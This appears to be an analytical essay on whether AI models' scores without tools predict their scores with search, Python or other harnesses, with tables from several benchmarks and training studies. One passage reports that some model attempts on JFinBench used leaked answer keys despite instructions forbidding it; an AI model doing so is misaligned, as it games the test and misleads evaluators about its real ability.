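Cheng and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher because its Python use was easy to copy. It wrote short pieces of code, 137 tokens on average, that reused earlier results. Another open model, MiniMax-M2.7, was about as accurate, but it used Python on only two thirds of the problems and wrote long programs that started from scratch each time. A 4B model that imitated GPT-OSS-120B called Python about 29 times per problem. One that imitated MiniMax-M2.7 called it about once, wrote nearly twice as much text, and was less accurate.

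They collected example rollouts on problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved much more often with Python than without. Choosing problems this way instead of at random raised the fine-tuned 4B model's score with Python on HMMT 2025 from 69.6% to 75.0%. It probably also taught the model that Python is nearly always worth using, which would make the text-only examples more important. They also dropped all rollouts longer than 16,000 tokens, which raised the HMMT score of the model trained on mixed examples from 78.3% to 82.5%.

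The length of the fine-tuning also mattered. After one pass through the examples, the 30B model called Python often, but the calls were of little use and its accuracy had fallen. One model at this stage got an error because it used the wrong name for a tool, then alternated between reloading a software library and repeating the failed call for more than 80 calls. After eight passes, the calls had become useful. After 16, accuracy on a single attempt was slightly higher than after eight, but the model had started to copy its teacher model's quirks. Reinforcement learning worked when it started from the eight-pass version but collapsed when it started from either of the other two.

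The second stage used 4,325 problems from competition books and puzzle websites, excluding any that a strong DeepSeek model solved in at least six of eight attempts. The reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers expected hard problems to make Python worth using without a bonus for calling it, and so avoided the pointless calls that such bonuses can encourage. Each problem appeared in two forms, one with Python and one in text only, so the model practiced both throughout.

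Training still collapsed when each batch of rollouts was used for four successive updates. By the later updates, the model had changed from the version that generated the rollouts. Training remained stable with a single update per batch.

### Tool-free scores after the full training

Without tools, the trained models do at least as well as the originals on nearly every test. The table gives accuracy in percent. IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and APEX 2025 contains olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero.

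| Test | 4B original, no Python | TRICE-4B, no Python | TRICE-4B, Python | 30B original, no Python | TRICE-30B, no Python | TRICE-30B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
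| APEX 2025 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The only loss is the 4B model's 3.3-point drop on AIME 2025. That exam has 30 problems, and the model attempted each one eight times, so the drop is eight fewer correct answers out of 240. A single problem that the model used to solve every time and now never solves could account for all of it.

For BeyondAIME, we can break down the whole improvement because scores with Python are available from before training. With Python, TRICE-30B scored 24.5 points higher than the original model. About 5 of those points also appear in the tool-free score. Another 8 come from eliminating the loss that access to Python caused before training, and the remaining 11.5 are what Python now adds. The 4B model's 21-point gain divides similarly, into 4.2, 4.0 and 12.8. A tool-free test would have shown about a fifth of the improvement in both cases, far less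 than it did for Ma and colleagues' models with a crop tool. On APEX 2025, it would have shown none of the 30B model's improvement.

The reason the tool-free scores rose is less clear. The models may have learned something about mathematics from practicing with Python that they can also use in text. A simpler explanation is that half of the problems in the reinforcement learning stage were text-only, and training on such problems improves reasoning in text. Cheng and colleagues don't report a version trained only on the text-only half, which would show whether practice with Python helped or hurt. Their results do show that a model can learn to rely heavily on Python and still reason well without it, if it keeps practicing both.

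### Reinforcement learning without imitation

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) found no loss in performance without tools, and they did not have to repair one during training. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use a search engine and Python on about 170,000 questions. Unlike the TRICE models, these learned from their own rollouts through reinforcement learning, without first imitating another model.

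Their method, called CARL, gives separate credit to each part of a rollout. A critic estimates the chance V that the final answer will be correct, and it does so before each search or program, once the result comes back, and again after the model has summarized the result. The advantage of each part is the change in this estimate:

A = V(after) − V(before)

For the final answer, the actual reward of 1 or 0 replaces V(after). Suppose the estimate starts at 0.4 and rises to 0.7 when a search finds the right page. The model's summary then leaves out the crucial fact, so the estimate falls to 0.5, and the final answer is wrong. The search gets +0.3, the summary −0.2 and the answer −0.5. Under plain GRPO, all three would get the same negative advantage.

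This also discourages unnecessary calls. If the model's estimated chance of answering correctly is already 95%, a search can raise it by at most 5 percentage points, but confusing results can lower it a lot. After training, the 7B model used a tool on 39% of the search questions that it could sometimes answer from memory, compared with 83% for a version trained with Search-R1's method on comparable data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the CARL model averaged 0.04 calls per question.

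The table shows accuracy without tools, before and after training. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

| Test, no tools | 7B before | 7B after | 3B before | 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.2% | 74.3% | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| GSM8K | 91.6% | 91.4% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.7% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

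The models' ability to predict ordinary text also stayed the same. Other studies of reinforcement learning found similar results. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, training with search did not change mathematics scores on tests without tools. Ma and colleagues' models did about equally well without the crop tool whether or not they had trained with it.

The training method probably partly explains the different results. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, whereas fine-tuning on GPT-OSS-120B's rollouts pushed Qwen3-4B-Thinking from almost no tool calls per problem toward dozens. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop when they fine-tuned the same 4B model on ReTool's examples.

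The CARL models also got plenty of practice without tools, since they were free to skip them during training and often did. Half of the rollouts used to prepare the critic came from a prompt that forbade tools. These rollouts trained the critic to predict success rather than training the model to write tool-free answers, but they may still have helped preserve tool-free behavior because the critic shares most of its network with the model.

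However, these tests were much less likely than the TRICE experiment to reveal a problem. The loops in that experiment developed over tens of thousands of tokens, on problems that lend themselves to code. GSM8K problems take a few lines of arithmetic, and CARL's training data included GSM8K. MMLU and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, which leave little room for a model to write a program and invent its output. Cheng and colleagues' imitation-only model might have done quite well on all three. Taking away the search engine on questions that need several facts would be a harder test for CARL, because its models learned to search most on those questions.

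Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a tool stops working. They chose 200 questions that the model could sometimes answer from memory, forced it to call the tool, and replaced the results.

| Result of the call | 7B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Working search | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| Passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

The models mostly fell back on memory and did not need the search to succeed. By contrast, the search agents in *LiveBrowseComp* abandoned most of their correct guesses when the supporting documents were no longer available. Those agents faced harder questions and a library full of pages that looked relevant, which probably made them more likely to rely on the search than on memory.

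Kumar and colleagues conclude that their CARL training "does not create tool dependence". The evidence supports this for short questions that the models can answer from their own knowledge. But the paper doesn't report how the original models performed with the same broken tools, so the test doesn't show whether CARL made the models more robust or they were already this robust.

### Tools that help before the model drops them

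Training with a tool might even improve a model's performance without it. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) report such a case in *Diversity Over Frequency* for questions about three-dimensional space, such as whether a man in a photograph is facing the baby or the dressing room. They started with Mini-o3, a 7B model that other researchers had already trained to zoom in on images, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 1,200 questions.

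At first about 20% of the model's rollouts included a zoom, but after 80 training steps only about 2% did, while its accuracy kept rising. The same happened on a larger set of 6,000 questions. Kim and colleagues repeated the training with a ban on zooming, with a bonus for correct answers that used a zoom, and with a term that encourages variety. The table gives accuracy on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions. Mini-o3 scored 54.5% on this benchmark before the training.

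| Training | Accuracy | Rollouts with a zoom at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | 2% |
| Zoom banned | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for zooming | 59.9% | 100% |
| Variety encouraged | 62.9% | 3% |
| Variety encouraged, zoom banned | 57.8% | 0% |

The variety term rewards the model for spreading its probabilities over more possible next tokens, a property measured by entropy. Its weight at each step is

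λ = 0.03 · max(0.9 − H, 0)

where H is the current average entropy, so the term switches itself off whenever H is above 0.9. With this term, the model wrote more varied reasoning and zoomed in on more varied parts of the image. With the bonus, it zoomed in far more often but kept looking at much the same places.

Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, which supports the model early in training and can later be removed. Standard training and training with the ban differ by only 1.1 points, about the size of the differences that Ma and colleagues found between training with and without a tool. Kim and colleagues report one run per method, so a second run might reverse the order.

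The zoom's 5.1-point advantage when variety is encouraged is harder to dismiss. By the end of training, only about 3% of rollouts still used a zoom. If the model zoomed as rarely on the test, those calls can explain at most about 3 points of the advantage, and the rest must come from better answers given without a zoom.

The ban may still exaggerate the benefit of zooming, because a model that had already learned to zoom was tested under unfamiliar conditions. It would have been fairer to compare against the version of the model that had never had a zoom tool. Mini-o3's own training may also have made it worse at some tasks. It scored 77.6% on CV-Bench-3D, a simpler test of depth perception, compared with a published 82.9% for the model it was built from. Different researchers ran the two tests, so part of the difference may come from the setup.

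In a further run, Kim and colleagues encouraged variety for only the first 60 steps, and the model still reached 62.5%. They take this as support for the idea of scaffolding. The run shows that early variety has a lasting effect, but not whether early zooming does, because the zoom remained available throughout. Removing the zoom after step 60 would have tested that directly.

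## Can scores with tools be predicted from scores without them?

A model trained both with and without tools can keep its ability to reason in text, so its tool-free score can be a fair measure of that ability. Predicting its tool-enabled score from its tool-free score is harder. A tool-free test can be a good guide to one aspect of tool-enabled performance, such as the score itself, the ranking of several models or the rate of progress, and a poor guide to another.

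### Mathematics close to 100%

With Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME and o3 scored 98.4%. When OpenAI took the most common answer from eight attempts, both models got every problem right. Without tools, o4-mini scored 92.7% and o3 scored 88.9%, according to published results that Luo and colleagues collected to compare with AgentMath.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of its GPT-5 announcement, repeats the earlier warning against comparing scores with Python to those of models without tools. It reports that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME without tools, which would look like a step backward from o4-mini's 99.5% with Python. The warning doesn't rule out comparing the same model's scores with and without tools.

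OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores with and without tools for two open models at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. The last column of the table shows the net share of tool-free failures that the tools removed, which is the gap between the two scores divided by the difference between 100 and the tool-free score.

| Model (reasoning effort) | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2025, with tools | Gap (points) | Failures removed |
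|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (low) | 37.1% | 57.5% | 20.4 | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (medium) | 72.1% | 90.4% | 18.3 | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (high) | 91.7% | 98.7% | 7.0 | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (low) | 50.4% | 72.9% | 22.5 | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium) | 80.0% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (high) | 92.5% | 97.9% | 5.4 | 72% |
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 | 86% |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | 6.8 | 93% |

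Adding a fixed number of points to every tool-free score would predict scores with tools poorly, because the gap between the two ranges from 5.4 to 22.5 points. For the four rows with tool-free scores around 90%, the tool-free score adds almost nothing to the prediction. Their scores with tools all fall between 97.9% and 99.5%, so a guess of 98% for all four would be off by at most 1.5 points.

When tool-free scores are lower, models with similar scores can end up further apart with tools. GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort gained 11.6 points from tools, while TRICE-4B, which scored 79.2% without them, gained 17.5.

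The gap can also shrink just because a better model has fewer failures for tools to remove. As GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its gap shrank by three quarters, even though the share of failures that tools removed increased from 45% to 72%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam leaves much more room for improvement. The table below combines three sources. The GPT-OSS scores are from OpenAI's model card, at high effort. The scores for four commercial models are from a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The rest are published scores that Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected in *AgentHop* to compare with their own benchmark. The table leaves out their DeepSeek entry because its score without tools comes from a related model.

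| Model | Developer | No tools | With tools | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | 8.7% | 17.2% | 8.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 10.9% | 17.3% | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 14.9% | 19.0% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 19.5% | 26.5% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Alibaba | 22.4% | 47.4% | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 24.3% | 48.5% | 24.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 30.1% | 50.2% | 20.1 |
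| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 31.0% | 52.3% | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 33.2% | 49.0% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |

The scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are the same in the notes and in Park and colleagues' list. Those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview appear only in the notes, so they are less certain.

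Scores are on average 13.3 points higher with tools. Adding 13.3 to each tool-free score predicts the score with tools to within about six points on average, but the prediction for Qwen3.5-35B is off by nearly 12. Qwen3.5-35B leads Gemma 4 31B by 2.9 points without tools and by 20.9 points with them, and this wider lead could not be predicted from the tool-free scores.

The gap between scores with and without tools is small for the weakest models, large in the middle and small again at the top. The maximum score of 100% can't fully explain the small gaps at the top, because Mythos Preview still failed 43% of the questions without tools. With tools, it failed 18% fewer questions, compared with 32% fewer for Qwen3.5-35B. Mythos Preview may already remember much of what weaker models have to look up, so the questions it still fails may be ones where a search doesn't help.

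The testing conditions could also be responsible. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview search with a blocklist, code execution and a total budget of 3 million tokens. For the same model, a weaker blocklist would probably produce a larger gap, and a smaller token budget would probably produce a smaller one. The questions can also differ between reports. According to a footnote in the GPT-5 announcement, its scores on this exam differ slightly from those in earlier posts because the earlier posts used an older version of the exam.

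### The order on Humanity's Last Exam

Tool-free scores are a better guide to order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the 13 models in the table, ρ is 0.93.

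Much of that agreement comes from models whose scores are far apart, such as Gemma 4 26B and Mythos Preview. The six models from Kimi K2.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which a buyer might have to choose between, span 14.3 points without tools but only 4.1 with them. Among these six, ρ is just 0.31. Gemini 3.1 Pro is first of the six without tools and fourth with them, and GLM-5.1 moves from fifth to second. Their scores with tools are so close that slightly different test conditions could easily change the order.

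### Twelve models on Japanese finance exams

A test by a single team avoids many of these differences. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) contains 321 questions from six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. All the exams took place in 2026, after every training cutoff that the models' developers reported.

In the tool-free test, each model had to answer in a single response. With tools, it could use a terminal and the web over many turns. The instructions forbade looking up answer keys, and a second model checked every attempt. In the harness that all the models shared, 8 of 11,556 attempts used a leaked answer, and these scored zero.

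Each model ran in two shared harnesses, Terminus-2 and mini-SWE-agent, and in its developer's own harness if the testing system supported it. The table uses each model's best result.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gap (points) | Missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 0.6 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 97.3 | 3.7 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | 94.2 | 5.4 | 48% |
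| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 92.9 | 9.5 | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | 91.0 | 11.1 | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.1 | 91.5 | 18.4 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 85.9 | 23.4 | 62% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 62.1 | 86.3 | 24.2 | 64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.1 | 74.7 | 15.6 | 38% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2 | 75.1 | 16.9 | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7 | 87.6 | 29.9 | 71% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 50.9 | 75.8 | 24.9 | 51% |

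Most tool-free errors came from missing knowledge, which models can often find online. Claude Fable 5 failed one accounting question in all three tool-free runs because it applied the rules from before a March 2026 amendment. With tools, it downloaded the current rules from the government's database and answered correctly in all three runs.

The order of the models changed little between the tests without tools and those with them (ρ = 0.87, or 0.83 using only the scores from Terminus-2), and the same three models led both. But Kimi K2.6, Mistral Large 4 and GLM 5.3 Flash were within 1.4 points of each other without tools and as much as 12.9 points apart with them.

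Sugiura and colleagues infer that a model's own knowledge helps it decide what to look up and how to use what it finds. That is plausible, but the ranking alone doesn't show it. Developers who put more computing power and better data into a model probably improve both its knowledge and its browser use, so the two could rise together even if neither helped the other.

They also report that tools improved every model's score, which is true in both shared harnesses but not in every developer's own harness. Fable 5 scored 91.9 in Anthropic's Claude Code, 3.9 points below its tool-free score. Kimi K2.6 scored 43.9 in Moonshot's Kimi Code, 15.2 points below its tool-free score and 30.8 points below its score in mini-SWE-agent.

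### Why weak models seem to gain the most

In JFinBench, models with lower tool-free scores tend to gain more from tools. The rank correlation between tool-free score and gap is −0.89, larger in magnitude than the 0.87 between the two scores. But the gap, G, is the score with tools (A₁) minus the tool-free score (A₀), and subtracting A₀ pushes the correlation downward whatever the tools do. The −0.89 may therefore overstate how easy the gap is to predict.

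Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 without tools, and 90, 95 and 90 with them. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is zero, so fitting a straight line to the tool-free scores doesn't help predict the scores with tools. But the gains from tools are 50, 35 and 10 points, and their correlation with the tool-free scores is −0.99.

Luck has a similar effect. A model that happens to do badly on the tool-free test has a lower A₀ and therefore a larger G. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of r, the correlation between A₀ and G is

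−√((1 − r) / 2)

If the tools do nothing and the models are all equally good, the scores differ only by chance and the expected value of r is 0. The formula then gives −0.71, so even useless tools would seem to help weak models most.

Luck plays only a small part in JFinBench, because each score is an average of three runs and the models' tool-free scores span 45 points. The more important effect there is that tools bring the scores closer together. The best straight line through the 12 pairs is

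A₁ ≈ 54.4 + 0.46 · A₀

so a model that is 10 points ahead without tools tends to be only 4.6 points ahead with them. Subtracting A₀ from both sides gives G ≈ 54.4 − 0.54 · A₀. The gap falls as the tool-free score rises, but this is the same line written differently and is no additional evidence of predictability.

The maximum score of 100 also contributes, because Fable 5 could gain at most 4.2 points while MiMo-V2.6-Flash could gain 49.1. The table's last column adjusts for this by dividing each gap by the points still available. Its rank correlation with the tool-free score is only −0.20, so weak models don't clearly gain a larger share of the points available to them.

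The line predicts A₁ with an error of less than two points for the five models with the highest tool-free scores. It is much less accurate for models with lower tool-free scores. It predicts 80.8 for GLM 5.3 Flash, which scored 87.6, and 81.4 for Kimi K2.6, which scored 74.7. The line was fitted to these 12 models, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

### Nineteen models searching through papers

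AgentHop tests a longer kind of search. Each of its 1,011 multiple-choice questions starts from a computer science paper, and the answer is in one or two other papers that the model has to find by following citations or searching. The model has seven tools, including one that reads a section of a paper. It can use at most 20 turns and 200,000 tokens, and each tool call also uses part of a fixed budget. A run that ends without an answer counts as wrong. In the tool-free test, the model is given only the question and four options.

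Across all 19 models, the correlation (ρ) between scores with tools and scores without them is 0.80. The table shows eight of the models, including the three that did worse with tools.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gap (points) | Runs with tools but no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4% | 89.1% | 15.7 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.3% | 79.0% | 19.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.3% | 54.7% | −2.6 | 31.1% |
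| GPT-5.3-Codex | 48.6% | 82.5% | 33.9 | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 24.5% | 23.6% | −0.9 | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.9% | 13.3% | −5.6 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 18.3% | 56.4% | 38.1 | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 44.1% | 32.0 | 9.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash lost points mainly because it ran out of tokens. When it answered, it was right about 79% of the time. The questions it answered were probably easier than average, but with a larger token budget it would likely have gained from the tools. Gemma 4 26B ran out of tokens more often. Qwen3-32B nearly always answered, but in 45% of its runs it never opened a section of any paper.

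The overall correlation between scores with and without tools is 0.80. Among the nine models that scored at least 25% without tools, the level expected from random guessing, ρ is 0.58. Without Gemini 3 Flash, which manages its tokens badly, ρ for the other eight is 0.93, so a single such model can make the prediction much less reliable.

For the ten models below 25%, tool-free scores are almost unrelated to ranking with tools (ρ = 0.04). Park and colleagues think these models were misled by wrong options designed to sound plausible. If so, the tool-free test measured how easily each model was misled, which matters much less once the model can read the papers.

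Adding tools can change the ranking even among the stronger models. GPT-5.4 scores 10.7 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex without tools but 3.5 points lower with them. GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage in the tool-free test because Park and colleagues used it to write one of the wrong options for each question, and it may recognize its own style. Small differences in scores with tools are unreliable for some models. Over three complete runs, Gemma 4 31B's score with tools ranged from 58.1% to 64.8%.

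Park and colleagues report that, among models that give valid answers without tools, those with lower tool-free scores gain more from tools. Over all 19 models, the rank correlation between tool-free score and gain is 0.01. For the eight stronger models, excluding Gemini 3 Flash, it is −0.86, but this is partly because the gain is calculated by subtracting the tool-free score.

Testing with tools doesn't necessarily make one benchmark a better guide to another. Ten models have published scores on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools, though the DeepSeek model's scores are approximate. The tool-free scores have a rank correlation of 0.78 with AgentHop accuracy, compared with 0.67 for the scores with tools. With so few models, the difference could be chance. BrowseComp also tests models with search, but its correlation with AgentHop accuracy is only 0.38, over a slightly different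 set of ten models. The kind of question and the harness's limits on the model can therefore matter more than whether both tests allow tools.

### Measuring progress

Scores without tools can predict the rate of progress with tools only if the gap between the two stays about the same from one model to the next. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score without tools rose by 16.8 points from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, while the score with tools rose by 11.6. Using the first increase to predict the second would have overstated the improvement with tools by almost half.

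Successive Kimi models show the same pattern on JFinBench. From K2.6 to K3.1 Pro, the tool-free score rose by 24.3 points and the best score with tools rose by 18.2. But the harness affects this comparison too. From K3 to K3.1 Pro, the tool-free score rose by 3.5 points, while the score with tools rose by 6.0 in Terminus-2 and 1.9 in Kimi Code but fell by 5.2 in mini-SWE-agent.

The gap between scores with and without tools had to narrow on the 2025 AIME, because GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools, which leaves room for a gap of at most 5.4 points. Gaps on Humanity's Last Exam have not generally narrowed. OpenAI's two open models from August 2025 had gaps of 4.1 and 6.4 points on that test, smaller than those of most of the 2026 models in the table. A clear trend over time is hard to see because the models come from different developers and were tested under different conditions.

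Codeforces, a programming competition site, rates contestants on a scale with no fixed maximum, so its ratings aren't capped the way percentage scores are. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved GPT-OSS-20B's rating by 864 points without tools and by 1,265 with them. Tools lowered its rating by 115 points at low effort and raised it by 286 at high effort. GPT-OSS-120B's rating rose by 868 points without tools and by 969 with them. These results show that a test without tools can understate progress when scores have room to rise, although raising a model's effort is not the same as moving to a newer model.

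### Calculation, lookup and research

For calculation, scores with tools are easy to predict near the top of the scale, but mainly because any capable model scores close to 100%. This doesn't help much in predicting scores on harder problems. TRICE-30B solved none of the APEX problems without tools but some with Python. A score of zero without tools doesn't show whether a model needs only an interpreter or can't even start the problem.

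Prediction also works well on questions where tools hardly help. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, tools added between 0.4 and 2.7 points to the GPT-OSS models' scores at every level of effort. The score without tools was therefore a close estimate of the score with them, at least for those models and tools.

JFinBench suggests that, when the task is looking up rules or facts, a test without tools can sort models into broad groups and estimate the strongest models' scores with tools fairly well. The estimate requires other models' scores with and without tools on the same questions, in a harness that works for the new model. It isn't accurate enough to choose between models with similar tool-free scores, or to predict how much tools will improve a weak model's score.

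Multi-step research is the least predictable of the three. AgentHop's tool-free scores were useful for most of the stronger models, but they didn't predict Gemini 3 Flash's collapse and were no use for models below chance. Models that end up with similar scores can also gain very different amounts from search, as *LiveBrowseComp* found for MiniMax and DeepSeek. On that study's questions about recent events, the tool-free scores were all too close to zero to predict the ranking.

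## Which test conditions match the way the models are used

How well a tool-free score predicts a score with tools depends on the harness, and a deployed model runs in many harnesses. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT plans, its own API, and the cloud platforms of Microsoft and Amazon. In ChatGPT, OpenAI decides which tools the model has and what it remembers from earlier steps, but API customers make many of these choices themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends that they keep the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and turn on compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it grows too long. ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex do both, but a customer who builds a harness from scratch can easily leave them out.

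A single product can also offer the same model at different strengths, so a model's deployed capability has no single value, even on one test. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computation, and OpenAI tests it separately where the setting could change the risks. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Pro scored 57.2% and the ordinary setting scored 52.2%, according to Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*.

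### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows how far the harness alone can move a score. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for a completed level is

min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical human player needed and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, so forgetting a rule and having to rediscover it is expensive.

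ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table gives results on the games that ARC Prize keeps private for testing commercial models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
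|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The published headline compares the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both, the difference is 35.9 points. The harnesses differ in the model's memory, not in whether it has a search engine or code interpreter, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of those tools.

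The harness also changes what a tester would conclude about reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, raising effort from low to max adds 45 points, but in the Provider Adapter it adds less than one. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the small differences in the third column could be due to chance.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view. A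 harness that removes that reasoning therefore puts them in unfamiliar conditions, much as taking Python away did to Cheng and colleagues' imitation-only model.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface, and because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The first reason is stronger, as the press coverage of Astra shows. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is 54.9 points instead of 92.1.

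But the same interface can handicap models unequally. If one developer trains its models to rely on retained reasoning and another trains them to write good notes, the Standard harness favors the second developer's models. Treating humans and machines equally doesn't clearly favor the Standard harness either. ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for both, but human players remember what they were thinking on the previous move. I expect a Codex customer to learn more from the Provider Adapter score, and a customer whose own harness drops the reasoning to learn more from the Standard score. ARC Prize now publishes both.

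In a third set-up, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize warns that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

### Leaderboards with and without tools

ARC Prize's policy is that tool use should be "opt-in, not opt-out", so it turns extra tools off unless a test's configuration explicitly allows them. It has a separate reason for not enabling web search, since a model's queries could leak private tasks onto the web. That is a good reason to leave search off during the test, but it has no bearing on whether people use the model with search.

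Scale AI, which created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, runs its official leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale tests each model on all the public questions with a standard prompt and uses o3-mini to compare the answers with the key. The exam is meant to measure depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, and looking things up would make both harder to measure. A competing leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, describes the questions as "Google-proof", which is too strong because some models score more than 20 points higher with tools.

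Scale removed many of the exam questions on which search helped. It looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with search, then had people check each one and remove those with answers that were easy to find. This makes the exam a better test of reasoning, but it also shrinks, by design, the gap between scores with and without tools. That gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much search helps with expert questions in general. Scale finished this check by April 2025, using versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models, and later agents can probably find much more.

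Zoom AI started its rival leaderboard partly because the official one and many others focus on models without tools. Its list better matches how people use these systems, but the scores are much harder to compare because they all come from the developers' own reports, and developers use different tools, budgets and filters against leaked answers. Zoom adds a badge if it finds any mention of filtering, and 10 of the 39 entries for the full exam have no badge. It warns that entries without a badge may still have been filtered, and that a badge doesn't prove the filter worked.

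Zoom does separate the full exam from the 2,158 questions that need no image, while many reports mix the two up. Grok 4 Heavy, a system from xAI, scored 44.4% on the full exam and 50.7% on the text-only part. That difference is as large as the one between some models' scores with and without tools. Zoom also has a stake in the results, since its own system is on both lists and ranks second on the text-only one.

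The official board compares models fairly, but it tests something users rarely do. Users often do what Zoom's board tests, though its comparison is uneven. A board that ran every agent itself, with the same filters and each developer's recommended settings, would be more useful than either but would cost far more.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers also test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If a test overstates the model's ability, they add safeguards they didn't need, but if it understates that ability, they may release a dangerous model without enough protection. The second error is much worse, so there is a strong case for testing the model with every tool an attacker would have.

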